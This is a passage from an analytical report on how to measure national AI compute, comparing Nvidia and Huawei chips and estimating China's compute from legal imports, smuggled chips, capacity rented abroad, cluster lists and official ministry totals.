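H100-equivalents also ignore memory. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, the H100 and H200 use the same logic die, but the H200 has six active stacks of faster high-bandwidth memory where the H100 has five, and is better at inference. Both count as exactly one H100e. The next table scores several chips by both arithmetic and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from memory. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives most of the underlying specifications.

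| Chip | Arithmetic speed (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 910B | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 1.0 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The H20 again gives the most extreme result. American rules limited its arithmetic speed but not its memory. Before it went on sale, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) calculated in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that it would run language models over 20% faster than the H100. The 1.5 million H20s that came to 220,000 H100e by arithmetic equal about 1.8 million H100s by memory bandwidth.

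Whether arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth is the better measure depends on how the chips are used, since arithmetic speed usually limits prefill and memory bandwidth limits decode. But a server can produce tokens for many users each time it reads the weights, which makes arithmetic speed matter more. Suppose a model has 50 billion weights, stored in FP8, and needs two operations per weight for each token. An H100 can read all the weights 66 times a second and can do the arithmetic for about 19,800 tokens a second. An H20 can read them 80 times a second but can do the arithmetic for only 2,960 tokens a second.

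| Users served together | H100, total tokens a second | H20, total tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 660 | 800 |
| 45 | 2,970 | 2,960 |
| 100 | 6,600 | 2,960 |
| 300 | 19,800 | 2,960 |

With ten users, the H20 is 21% faster than the H100, but with 300 the H100 is almost seven times as fast. Serving 300 users at once costs less per token but takes more memory, because the server stores a record of each conversation. Real servers must also read that record for every token, so memory bandwidth limits them sooner than this simple model implies. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) presents a fuller model that includes arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and network delays. It searches over the number of users per batch and the ways of splitting a language model across chips to find the fastest response at each cost per token. Such a model gives no single performance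 ratio between two chips, because the ratio changes with the speed that users want.

The gap between two countries' AI compute depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI compared Nvidia's 2026 output with what Huawei could make that year using only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia's output is nearly 200 times as large by arithmetic speed and 71 times as large by memory bandwidth. Both figures start from an estimate that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory. Nvidia's chips have 2.7 times as much arithmetic speed per gigabyte as Huawei's, and 73 × 2.7 gives the gap of nearly 200. They have only 0.96 times as much bandwidth per gigabyte, so the bandwidth gap is slightly below 73.

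Neither number covers Huawei's full output, because most of its chips in 2026 use stockpiled, smuggled or slower memory. Including those chips, Epoch AI puts the arithmetic gap at about 25 times. The arithmetic figures are the better guide for training, which processes large batches and, like prefill, keeps the arithmetic units busy. The bandwidth figure is a better guide for a chatbot that must answer each user quickly. Huawei may lose ground on bandwidth, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in bandwidth per gigabyte to reach 2.9 times by 2028 as Nvidia's newer memory comes into use.

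Memory bandwidth is also an incomplete measure, because large models run across many chips that must exchange data. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI, while its eight-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A country whose H100e total kept pace with the world's could therefore have fallen behind in inference if it had bought older designs.

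Direct tests avoid some of these choices but run into the same difficulty. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) introduces a benchmark from Edinburgh and Imperial College London that runs realistic tasks on chips from several makers. Its developers publish a map of which hardware suits which job but decline to rank the chips, because the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest.

### Do larger systems make up for weaker chips?

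Huawei's defenders object that comparing single chips misses its main strength, which is linking many chips together. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks so that they work almost as one machine, whereas Nvidia's NVL72 links 72 chips. According to Blablová and Rahman's specifications, a CloudMatrix has about 1.8 times the FP16 speed and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth of an NVL72 with B200s. IEEE ComSoc reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's chairman, has acknowledged that a single Ascend cannot match Nvidia's chips but maintains that Huawei's larger systems, which it calls SuperPoDs, are the most powerful in the world.

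This is a good argument about what one machine can do, but it does not raise the national total. A CloudMatrix uses more than five times as many chips as an NVL72, and an H100e total already counts them all. Huawei's 600,000 or so 910Cs from 2025 would fill about 1,560 CloudMatrix systems. The three million Blackwells that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October of that year would fill nearly 41,700 NVL72 racks, with 15 times the total arithmetic speed.

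Linking chips can still raise the share of their speed that a job uses, since chips in a large training run spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. Each 910C can send 0.4 TB/s to the other chips in a CloudMatrix, while each Blackwell can send 0.9 TB/s within its rack but only 0.1 TB/s beyond it. A job that fits inside one Nvidia rack therefore communicates more than twice as fast there as on a CloudMatrix, but a job that needs constant traffic among several hundred chips could run better on Huawei's network. Nvidia's customers rarely need that many chips, because about 130 B200s match the arithmetic speed of a whole CloudMatrix, and software can keep most of the heavy traffic inside each of the two racks that hold them.

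Huawei's next system is harder to judge. Huawei plans to ship the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips, at the end of 2026. In FP4, that many chips have the same arithmetic speed as about 17 racks of B300s. Huawei says each chip can send data into the network at roughly 1 TB/s, but Epoch AI points out that two distant chips may communicate much more slowly, because their traffic passes through several layers of shared switches. Huawei has not published the bandwidth between the two halves of the system, which would show how serious the congestion is. The design should suit "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the model, since Huawei reports that 96% of the messages are only two bytes long. But it needs far more switches and optical links, which use power and break down.

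Published speeds are also upper limits, and how close a chip gets to its limit depends heavily on software. Blablová and Rahman cite SemiAnalysis tests in which the H100 reached 70% to 75% of its peak on large matrix multiplications. They also cite a test by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in which the 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance. The 910C's published speed is 76% of the H100's, so a count in H100-equivalents would overstate its performance by about a quarter.

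Blablová and Rahman convert DeepSeek's result into 593 TFLOP/s by taking 60% of the H100's theoretical speed. This figure is about 80% of the 910C's peak, which would make the Huawei chip more efficient than Nvidia's. But DeepSeek presumably compared the chips' measured speeds, and 60% of the H100's measured speed is 420 to 450 TFLOP/s, less than 60% of the 910C's peak.

The software gap is clearest in training. Huawei's programming tools, CANN, are much younger than Nvidia's CUDA, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends with Huawei's engineers on site, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips. Many Chinese teams now use Ascends for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training, so an H100e of Ascends currently adds less to China's training capacity than an H100e of Nvidia chips.

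That could change without Huawei shipping any extra chips. Chinese developers are short of compute, so they have a strong incentive to find and fix the faults in CANN. Epoch AI expects their work to improve it, though it judges the effort to be at an early stage. Better software can make a large difference even on mature hardware. In one SemiAnalysis test, the same rack of B300s produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another.

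## Does making AI chips mean having them?

AI chips mostly leave the countries that make them. Factories in Taiwan produce 92% of the world's leading-edge logic, according to figures Akimitsu compiled, and the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Yet every large owner of AI compute that Epoch AI lists by name is American. Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents (H100e), a quarter of the world's total and more than four times as many as all Chinese companies combined. The Institute for Progress estimates that roughly 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

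TSMC makes chips to other companies' designs. Those companies either keep the chips, as Google has done with its TPUs, or sell them to cloud providers, most of which are American. So a record year for Taiwanese chip output adds mainly to American compute.

Sales records can also put chips in the wrong country. Customers with headquarters in Taiwan supplied around 20% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026. Many of them assemble servers for other companies, and Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from these customers came from end customers in the United States and Europe. According to CSIS, Singapore was the billing address for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025 but the shipping address for only 2%. An estimate based on billing addresses would have made Singapore's share about nine times too large.

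### How Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer sold, mainly from reported revenue and average prices, and then divides them among buyers. It assigns all the TPUs sold up to the end of 2025 to Google and all of Amazon's own chips to Amazon, because it found no sign that outside customers had received any. It assigns all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers. Nvidia's chips are harder to divide because the company sells to many buyers and doesn't name them.

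Nvidia discloses that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts have estimated how much of that comes from each. Epoch AI averaged estimates from Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, which gave Microsoft 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through 2024, Meta 9.5%, and Amazon and Google 7% each. Together the four companies accounted for 42.5% of total revenue. Data centres supplied about 88% of Nvidia's revenue, so the four companies' share of data-centre revenue was about 48%.

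Big buyers also get discounts, so they receive more chips than their share of revenue implies. If they make up a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, each of their dollars buys this many times as many chips as the average dollar:

(1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

With *h* at 50% and *d* between 5% and 10%, they get 3% to 6% more chips per dollar.

Epoch AI checked its estimates against companies' capital spending. If Meta had kept an 11% share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, the share of Meta's capital spending going to Nvidia would have fallen in a year when Meta was rapidly building for AI. Epoch AI found that implausible and raised its estimate of Meta's revenue share to about 13%. It used the disclosed power capacity of CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company, to estimate that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100e in operation at the end of 2025. The compute-to-power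 ratio at OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, gives an estimate of 734,000, which is 6% lower.

The weakest part of the method is its evidence for 2025. The analysts' splits date from January 2025 or earlier, but Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024. Most of the stock therefore comes from the year with the least evidence about who bought it. Mistakes could wrongly assign a lot of compute between Microsoft and Oracle. They matter less for China, because Nvidia sold Chinese customers mostly special models designed around American export rules, and Epoch AI estimates those separately.

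Epoch AI's total for China is roughly 1.12 million H100e, or just over 5% of the world's 20 million. Nvidia chips account for roughly 400,000 of that, AMD chips for 20,000 and Huawei chips for 700,000. The total excludes smuggled chips, capacity rented abroad and accelerators from other Chinese designers.

### China's four sources of compute

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, tried to count all of these sources. Analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated each one separately, with a 90% range.

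| Source | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chips of Chinese design | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the world's AI compute, nearly three times the share Epoch AI gives for China. Chinese-designed chips, the only source a Chinese output figure could include, make up less than a third of the total. The range for the total is probably too wide. Its ends are close to what you get by adding the four low estimates and the four high estimates, so the true total would reach either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. Errors in separate estimates usually partly cancel out.

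Legal imports are the most certain of the four, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data for legal imports.

| Chips that China bought legally | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | 36,000 | 22,000 |

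The H800 was a version of the H100 with slower links to other chips. Nvidia could sell it to China for about a year, until the rules changed in October 2023. It made up 6% of the chips but a quarter of the compute. The weak H20 made up three-quarters of the chips and about half of the compute. Sales of the much faster H200 stalled and had added nothing by the end of 2025.

### Huawei chips made from Taiwanese silicon

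Huawei's chips account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese designs. Production of many of these chips began in Taiwan. TSMC made Huawei's original Ascend 910 until American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Press reports named SMIC as the maker of the later 910B, so China appeared able to produce AI chips in large numbers despite the export controls.

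TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B in 2024 and found that TSMC had made the logic die. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* was sceptical, arguing that Huawei could not have passed off such a complex chip as another company's design. But TSMC soon stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip company that had ordered a part closely resembling the Ascend 910, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei, though an unnamed Taiwanese official later acknowledged to the New York Times that the chips had reached Huawei.

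Government officials told CSIS in early 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million dies, and Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million that September. Both figures are minimums, so they don't contradict each other. With two dies in each Ascend 910C and 75% of packages surviving assembly, two million dies are enough for 750,000 910Cs, or about 570,000 H100e. The higher figure is enough for 1.09 million 910Cs, or about 830,000 H100e. Even the smaller amount exceeds all of China's legal imports.

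Huawei's dies from TSMC make its chip shipments very weak evidence of what Chinese factories can produce. Patel and colleagues counted 1.3 million Ascends for 2024 and 2025. If all the 2024 chips were 910Bs, the total contained almost two million dies, and Huawei would have used about 2.5 million to make them at an 80% packaging yield. SMIC had to make at least half a million of those dies if TSMC supplied two million, but none if TSMC supplied 2.9 million.

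SMIC did make Ascend dies in this period, and Patel and colleagues expected it to produce nearly 2.5 million in 2025. Memory was too scarce to use them all, so the shipments could have contained almost any mixture of the two companies' dies. An analyst who credited every shipped die to SMIC and assumed 14 good dies per wafer would have concluded that SMIC used about 7,300 wafers a month for Ascends over two years. If they assumed fewer wafers, they would have inferred a much better yield than SMIC had. Either mistake would make Chinese manufacturing look stronger than the evidence warranted.

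The same dies affect forecasts, because Huawei could use them only once. Patel and colleagues expected them to run out by about mid-2026, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile of foreign dies and memory during the year. Shipments of the Ascend 950 are better evidence of domestic manufacturing, because SMIC makes its smaller, newly designed logic die.

### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

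Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates how many accelerators reached China in violation of American export controls in 2024 and 2025. It estimates both how many chips went missing abroad and how many were on sale in China. The two numbers should be about the same, because every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer in China.

For the first count, Epoch AI compiled cases from indictments and investigative journalism. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), and two of them account for 89% of the compute. One is a US indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, which Epoch AI converts to 141,000 H100e. The other, at 111,000 H100e, is based on press reports about the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent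 to only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

Epoch AI adjusted the total down for uncertainty in the reported cases, then up for cases that nobody had discovered. It assumed that about 80% of the reporting was accurate, valued the servers in the Supermicro case at between $1.25 billion and the alleged $2.5 billion, and allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips had gone to China. Scaling up for undiscovered cases required a guess at the detection rate, the share of smuggling that becomes public. Its median guess was 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note. It drew on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), reasoning that an investigator who catches a repeat offender can also uncover earlier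 deals.

This method gave a median of 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mostly because of uncertainty about the detection rate, the share of the total that known cases account for. At a rate of 25%, the median implies that known cases delivered about 130,000 H100e. If those cases were only 10% of the total, the total would be 1.3 million, and if they were 80%, it would be about 165,000. Those two totals span nearly the whole range, with no change in the evidence about individual cases.

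For the second count, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sold. It adapted this model from a study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Near the middle of those ranges, 75 vendors would sell 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 in total. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which raises the total to roughly 146,000. A few very large sellers could push the true number far higher. Over both years, this method gave a median of 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

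Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the one based on missing chips because indictments list specific quantities. The median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's, not counting rented capacity. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of the compute in China.

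The low end of the combined range, 290,000, is probably too high. It is above the low end of either method alone, which makes sense only if the two methods have separate sources of error. But they share several cases, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the chips journalists saw on sale may include some from the Supermicro case. Epoch AI also considers it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000, although its model gives at least a 5% chance that it doesn't.

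The other two public estimates are lower. The table uses Epoch AI's version of the CNAS results, which differs slightly from the 140,000-chip figure CNAS published.

| Quantity | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 136,000 | n/a | 169,000 |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | n/a | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e in 2024 | 103,000 | n/a | 159,000 |
| H100e in 2025 | n/a | 312,000 | 480,000 |
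| H100e in both years | n/a | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's chip count for 2025 is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its compute estimate is 54% higher because it assumes that smugglers brought in more of Nvidia's fast Blackwell chips. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes fewer old A100s than CNAS did. ChinaTalk's total for both years is slightly inconsistent because it treats all 140,000 chips that CNAS estimated for 2024 as H100s, although about a third were A100s in the CNAS model. Counting them as 103,000 H100 equivalents instead would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000.

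All three estimates fall within one another's ranges, but this is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed from the CNAS model. An error in the assumed number of vendors or their sales would therefore affect all three. The estimates also change a lot with each new case. News of the Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

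Trade records are little help in checking these numbers. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade records and found 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. The Supermicro indictment alone alleges nearly 200 times as much. C4ADS counted only shipments it could trace, so its total is a minimum and doesn't show the larger estimates are wrong.

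### Capacity that China rents abroad

Chinese companies may get more compute from chips they rent in other countries than from all the accelerators Chinese firms have designed. For example, W.Media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) reports that ByteDance is working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to use 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. Those chips would provide as much compute as about 83,000 Nvidia H100s, more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all the AI chips that Baidu's chip unit and Cambricon had sold between them.

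None of this capacity would appear in China's production or import figures. TSMC makes the dies in Taiwan, and a server maker called Aivres sells the finished machines to Aolani. The machines go to Malaysia, and ByteDance uses them over a network. If a foreign subsidiary pays the rent, the payment may not appear in China's imports of services either. In Epoch AI's ownership data, a chip that ByteDance rents from Oracle likewise counts as American.

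Contracts like these are common. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that Tencent had agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s. At least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations had also sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. In Southeast Asia, Chinese customers had reserved much of the new capacity for five to seven years. These deals were legal under American law when Carnegie described them in May 2026.

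Estimates of how much US compute China rents through the cloud vary more than those for any other source. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set the lower bound at 670,000 H100e, based on reported deals. For the upper bound, King started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't rent out compute, which left about 16 million. Subtracting the capacity that American AI labs use left 11 million, and a closer look at smaller owners reduced this to about 9 million. This is all the compute that anyone could rent commercially, so it is almost no guide to how much Chinese companies actually use. King thought the true figure was probably close to 670,000 if the reports were accurate.

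ChinaTalk's estimate of 1,026,000 is about 50% higher. It added up likely ranges for known projects, the largest of which was an Oracle data centre in Johor, Malaysia, that serves ByteDance, and then scaled up the total to allow for unreported deals. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would answer. Reported deals can also overstate how much hardware is running at a given date. When news of Aolani's ByteDance project came out in March 2026, Aolani said it was operating about $100 million of hardware, or 4% of the planned $2.5 billion.

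The delay in sending data to distant data centres seems unlikely to be a serious obstacle to Chinese companies using this capacity for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubts they can do so because of it. The chips in a training run exchange most of their data inside the data centre, and Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have been training their latest language models in Southeast Asia. A more important limit is that the capacity is spread over many sites and providers, so no single developer can use all of it for one model.

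The American government also lacked a clear count. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that an American agency was still mapping how Chinese firms rented chips overseas. In November, Chinese AI companies hurried to rent more capacity abroad because they expected new restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

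The restrictions came within days. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reported a new rule that requires a licence for any data centre in the world that serves companies headquartered in China above 12 million units of total processing power. The American government normally calculates this figure by multiplying a chip's speed in TFLOP/s by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. ByteDance's planned capacity in Malaysia is more than 100 times larger. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, which matters for a company like ByteDance.

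Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad, according to Chan (2026), *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days from the rule's start to get a licence. If the US government refuses most applications, Chinese companies could lose access to hundreds of thousands of H100e while China's chip output continues to rise.

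## Do announced clusters and official computing-power totals fill the gap?

Another way to estimate a country's AI compute is to count the machines it has installed. Researchers compile lists of clusters, which are groups of AI chips linked to work on one job, and China's government publishes a national total for "intelligent computing power". Neither includes phone chips or car controllers. But the lists cover only a small part of the world's systems, and outsiders can't check how Chinese officials arrive at their total.

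### How complete are the lists of clusters?

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists systems that opened between 2019 and early 2025. Each system had to use AI chips on a single campus and have at least 1% of the speed of the fastest system at the time, a threshold of about 2,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) by March 2025.

The researchers searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", one 12-day window at a time, and used a language model to extract system names and chip counts from the results. They found about 2,500 candidates in more than 20,000 web pages and checked each one by hand. They added machines from the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, and two Chinese-speaking analysts ran separate searches for systems in China.

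Across the 470 running systems analysed in the paper, the United States had 850,000 H100e, China 110,000 and the European Union 50,000. The United States had about 75% of the total 16-bit arithmetic speed and China 15%. The size of the American lead over China also depends on the measure, since the American systems were 4.8 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic but had 7.7 times as many H100e. One likely reason is that the paper divided the 16-bit speed of chips without an 8-bit mode by the H100's 8-bit speed, which halves their H100e count.

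Pilz and colleagues compared their list with public estimates of chip production. The last column below is calculated from the two before it. For the H100 and H200, the paper gives 20% to 37%, slightly more than its own counts imply.

| Chip | Estimated production | Chips in the list | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 2.5 to 4.5 million | 830,000 | 18–33% |
| Nvidia A100 | 1.5 to 3 million | 234,000 | 8–16% |
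| AMD MI300 | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
| Google TPUs | Over 4 million | 95,000 | Under 3% |
| Nvidia H800 and A800 | Over 200,000 | 2,000 | 1% at most |
| Nvidia H20 | 1 million | 0 | 0% |
| All AI chips | 9.6 to 13.1 million | 1.2 million | 9–13% |

Coverage depends on who gains from publicity. Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers and like to advertise successful projects, while Google uses its TPUs internally and has little reason to describe more than a few large systems. Governments usually announce their machines. The list includes 43% of the H100s that Meta reportedly owned at the end of 2024, but only 3% of ByteDance's Hopper chips and none of Apple's.

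Chinese owners have another reason to stay silent, because American sanctions have followed some of their announcements. China stopped submitting systems to the Top500 in 2022. Chinese announcements often omit the type of chip or the number format, and some give only a number of server racks. The H20, the most common chip among China's legal imports, is missing from the researchers' list. The researchers knew of 30,000 H20s that the developer DeepSeek probably owned, but left them out because they were unsure whether the chips were in one place.

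Pilz and colleagues argue that their country shares are still reliable. As a check, they compared the Chinese systems on their list with IDC's estimate of all the 16-bit compute in China. The list covered 10% to 20% of IDC's total in each year from 2020 to 2024, similar to the list's estimated coverage worldwide.

A range of 10% to 20% still allows a large error in a national share. The table below shows the American and Chinese totals scaled up under different assumptions.

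| Coverage assumed | United States (H100e) | China (H100e) | China's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of both | 5.7 million | 730,000 | 11% |
| 10% of American, 20% of Chinese | 8.5 million | 550,000 | 6% |
| 20% of American, 10% of Chinese | 4.3 million | 1.1 million | 21% |

Changes in the list's coverage also distort trends. Its coverage of China doubled in 2024, so the Chinese compute on the list grew 3.5-fold while IDC's total for China grew only 1.7-fold.

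Newer lists are larger but have similar problems. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* uses 482 clusters from Epoch AI's version of the dataset and puts the United States at 77.6% and China at 10.8%. Epoch AI also tracks large data centres individually. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 this list had more than 60 sites, running or under construction, with about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Only three of the 60 largest were in China.

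By 3 December, Epoch AI's *Methodology* put the list's coverage at 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, and Epoch AI includes smaller sites abroad to make the list more balanced. A country's share of the list therefore depends partly on where Epoch AI has looked. Customs records are a better basis for estimating national shares because they don't depend on anyone announcing a cluster. Epoch AI uses them to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

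### Plans, announcements and duplicates

Pilz and colleagues kept planned systems out of their totals. Their dataset had 113 planned systems with about 920,000 H100s, more than all the H100s and H200s in the running systems. Some of those chips may already have been in the production estimates, so adding planned systems would have made coverage look better than it was.

Plans can fail for lack of chips. Quartz reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in China's western deserts, but the American government had not granted the licences they needed to buy them legally. The plan is evidence of demand and construction, but it does not show that any of the chips arrived.

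Plans also fail for other reasons. Epoch AI found from satellite images that Microsoft had paused the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025. An analyst relying on the original announcement would have counted that phase too early.

A product launch is even weaker evidence. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reported the public debut in Shanghai of the Dawning 8000, which it called China's first domestically produced cluster of 100,000 cards. Visitors to the trade fair saw a wall of server racks. The finished system would provide 35,000 H100e if its cards were as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910B, or 76,000 if they matched the 910C, but only once someone had bought the cards and switched them on.

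National targets are plans too. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports a goal set by the industry ministry. One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second. If the target counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 9.9 million H100e, half of what the world had bought by the end of 2025.

Several reports can also describe the same machine. Pilz and colleagues set aside 92 entries that they judged more than 25% likely to be duplicates, and they removed older systems once newer ones had replaced them. Chinese computing zones sometimes publish one total for several campuses. Officials reported in 2025 that the data-centre cluster at Qingyang, in Gansu province, had passed 50 EFLOPS. A list that included both this figure and the individual data centres there would count the same chips twice.

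### What China's official total contains

*我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026) reports that China's intelligent computing power reached 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. The figure comes from the industry ministry. CGTN (2026) gave the March total in the 16-bit format (FP16). It also reported that more than 80% of the capacity was in eight national hubs, which suggests that the total counts equipment installed in China and excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

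An H100's FP16 speed is 0.989 PFLOPS, and one EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS. The conversion is therefore:

2,592,000 PFLOPS ÷ 0.989 PFLOPS = 2.62 million H100e

The table applies the same conversion to earlier totals. The ministry's growth rate implies the figure for September 2025.

| End of | Official total (EFLOPS) | H100e | Increase since previous quarter (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,054 (implied) | 1.07 million | n/a |
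| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million | 540,000 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million | 300,000 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million | 310,000 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 million | 410,000 |

The increase in the last quarter of 2025 looks suspicious because it slightly exceeds the compute in all the Ascends that Huawei made that year, and growth was much slower in the next two quarters. Companies may have installed a backlog of chips, or officials may have added existing facilities to the count. The ministry may also have calculated its 146% from a revised figure for 2025, as the statistics bureau does for chip output.

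A much larger break occurs a year earlier. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) cited the ministry's figure for the end of 2024 as 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power, while IDC estimated 725 EFLOPS in FP16 for the same date. A rise from 90 to 1,590 EFLOPS would mean China's AI compute grew almost 18-fold in 2025, whereas starting from IDC's figure implies that it roughly doubled.

A change of number format probably explains most of the jump. AI chips' matrix-multiplication circuits work mainly in 16 bits or fewer, so an H100 is about 15 times as fast in FP16 as in 32-bit arithmetic. A 32-bit total could easily be an eighth of the 16-bit total for the same chips. The 90 EFLOPS can't be a full FP16 count, because it equals only 91,000 H100e, and China had legally bought more than twice that much computing power from Nvidia by the end of 2023.

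Comparisons with the Top500 are misleading for a similar reason. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared the ministry's 1,882 EFLOPS with the Chinese machines in that ranking, which tests 64-bit arithmetic. The article acknowledged that the figures are not directly comparable and that the ministry's total would shrink to between 120 and 230 EFLOPS by the ranking's standard. Even the adjusted total is roughly 400 to 700 times China's Top500 total, mainly because Chinese owners had stopped submitting their machines.

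One submission can greatly change such a ranking. In June 2026 a Chinese machine called LineShine, which has no AI accelerators, took first place with a 64-bit speed of about 2.2 exaflops, around seven times the combined speed of all the Chinese machines in the comparison. Tom's Hardware reports that LineShine came fourth on a test closer to AI training, with less than half the speed of El Capitan, the American machine it had overtaken.

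### How does the official total compare with independent estimates?

The official total for the end of 2025 equals 1.61 million H100e. ChinaTalk's estimate for the same period is 1.82 million, excluding capacity rented abroad. Epoch AI's figures for legal imports, Huawei's chips and smuggled chips add up to 1.78 million, or nearly 2 million with ChinaTalk's count of other Chinese designs. The official total is 10% to 20% lower than these independent estimates.

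Part of that gap is expected, because the independent estimates count chips that China has acquired, while the ministry presumably counts installed chips. Epoch AI thought that about four-fifths of the compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025 was running. At that rate, the independent estimates would fall to between 1.4 and 1.6 million H100e.

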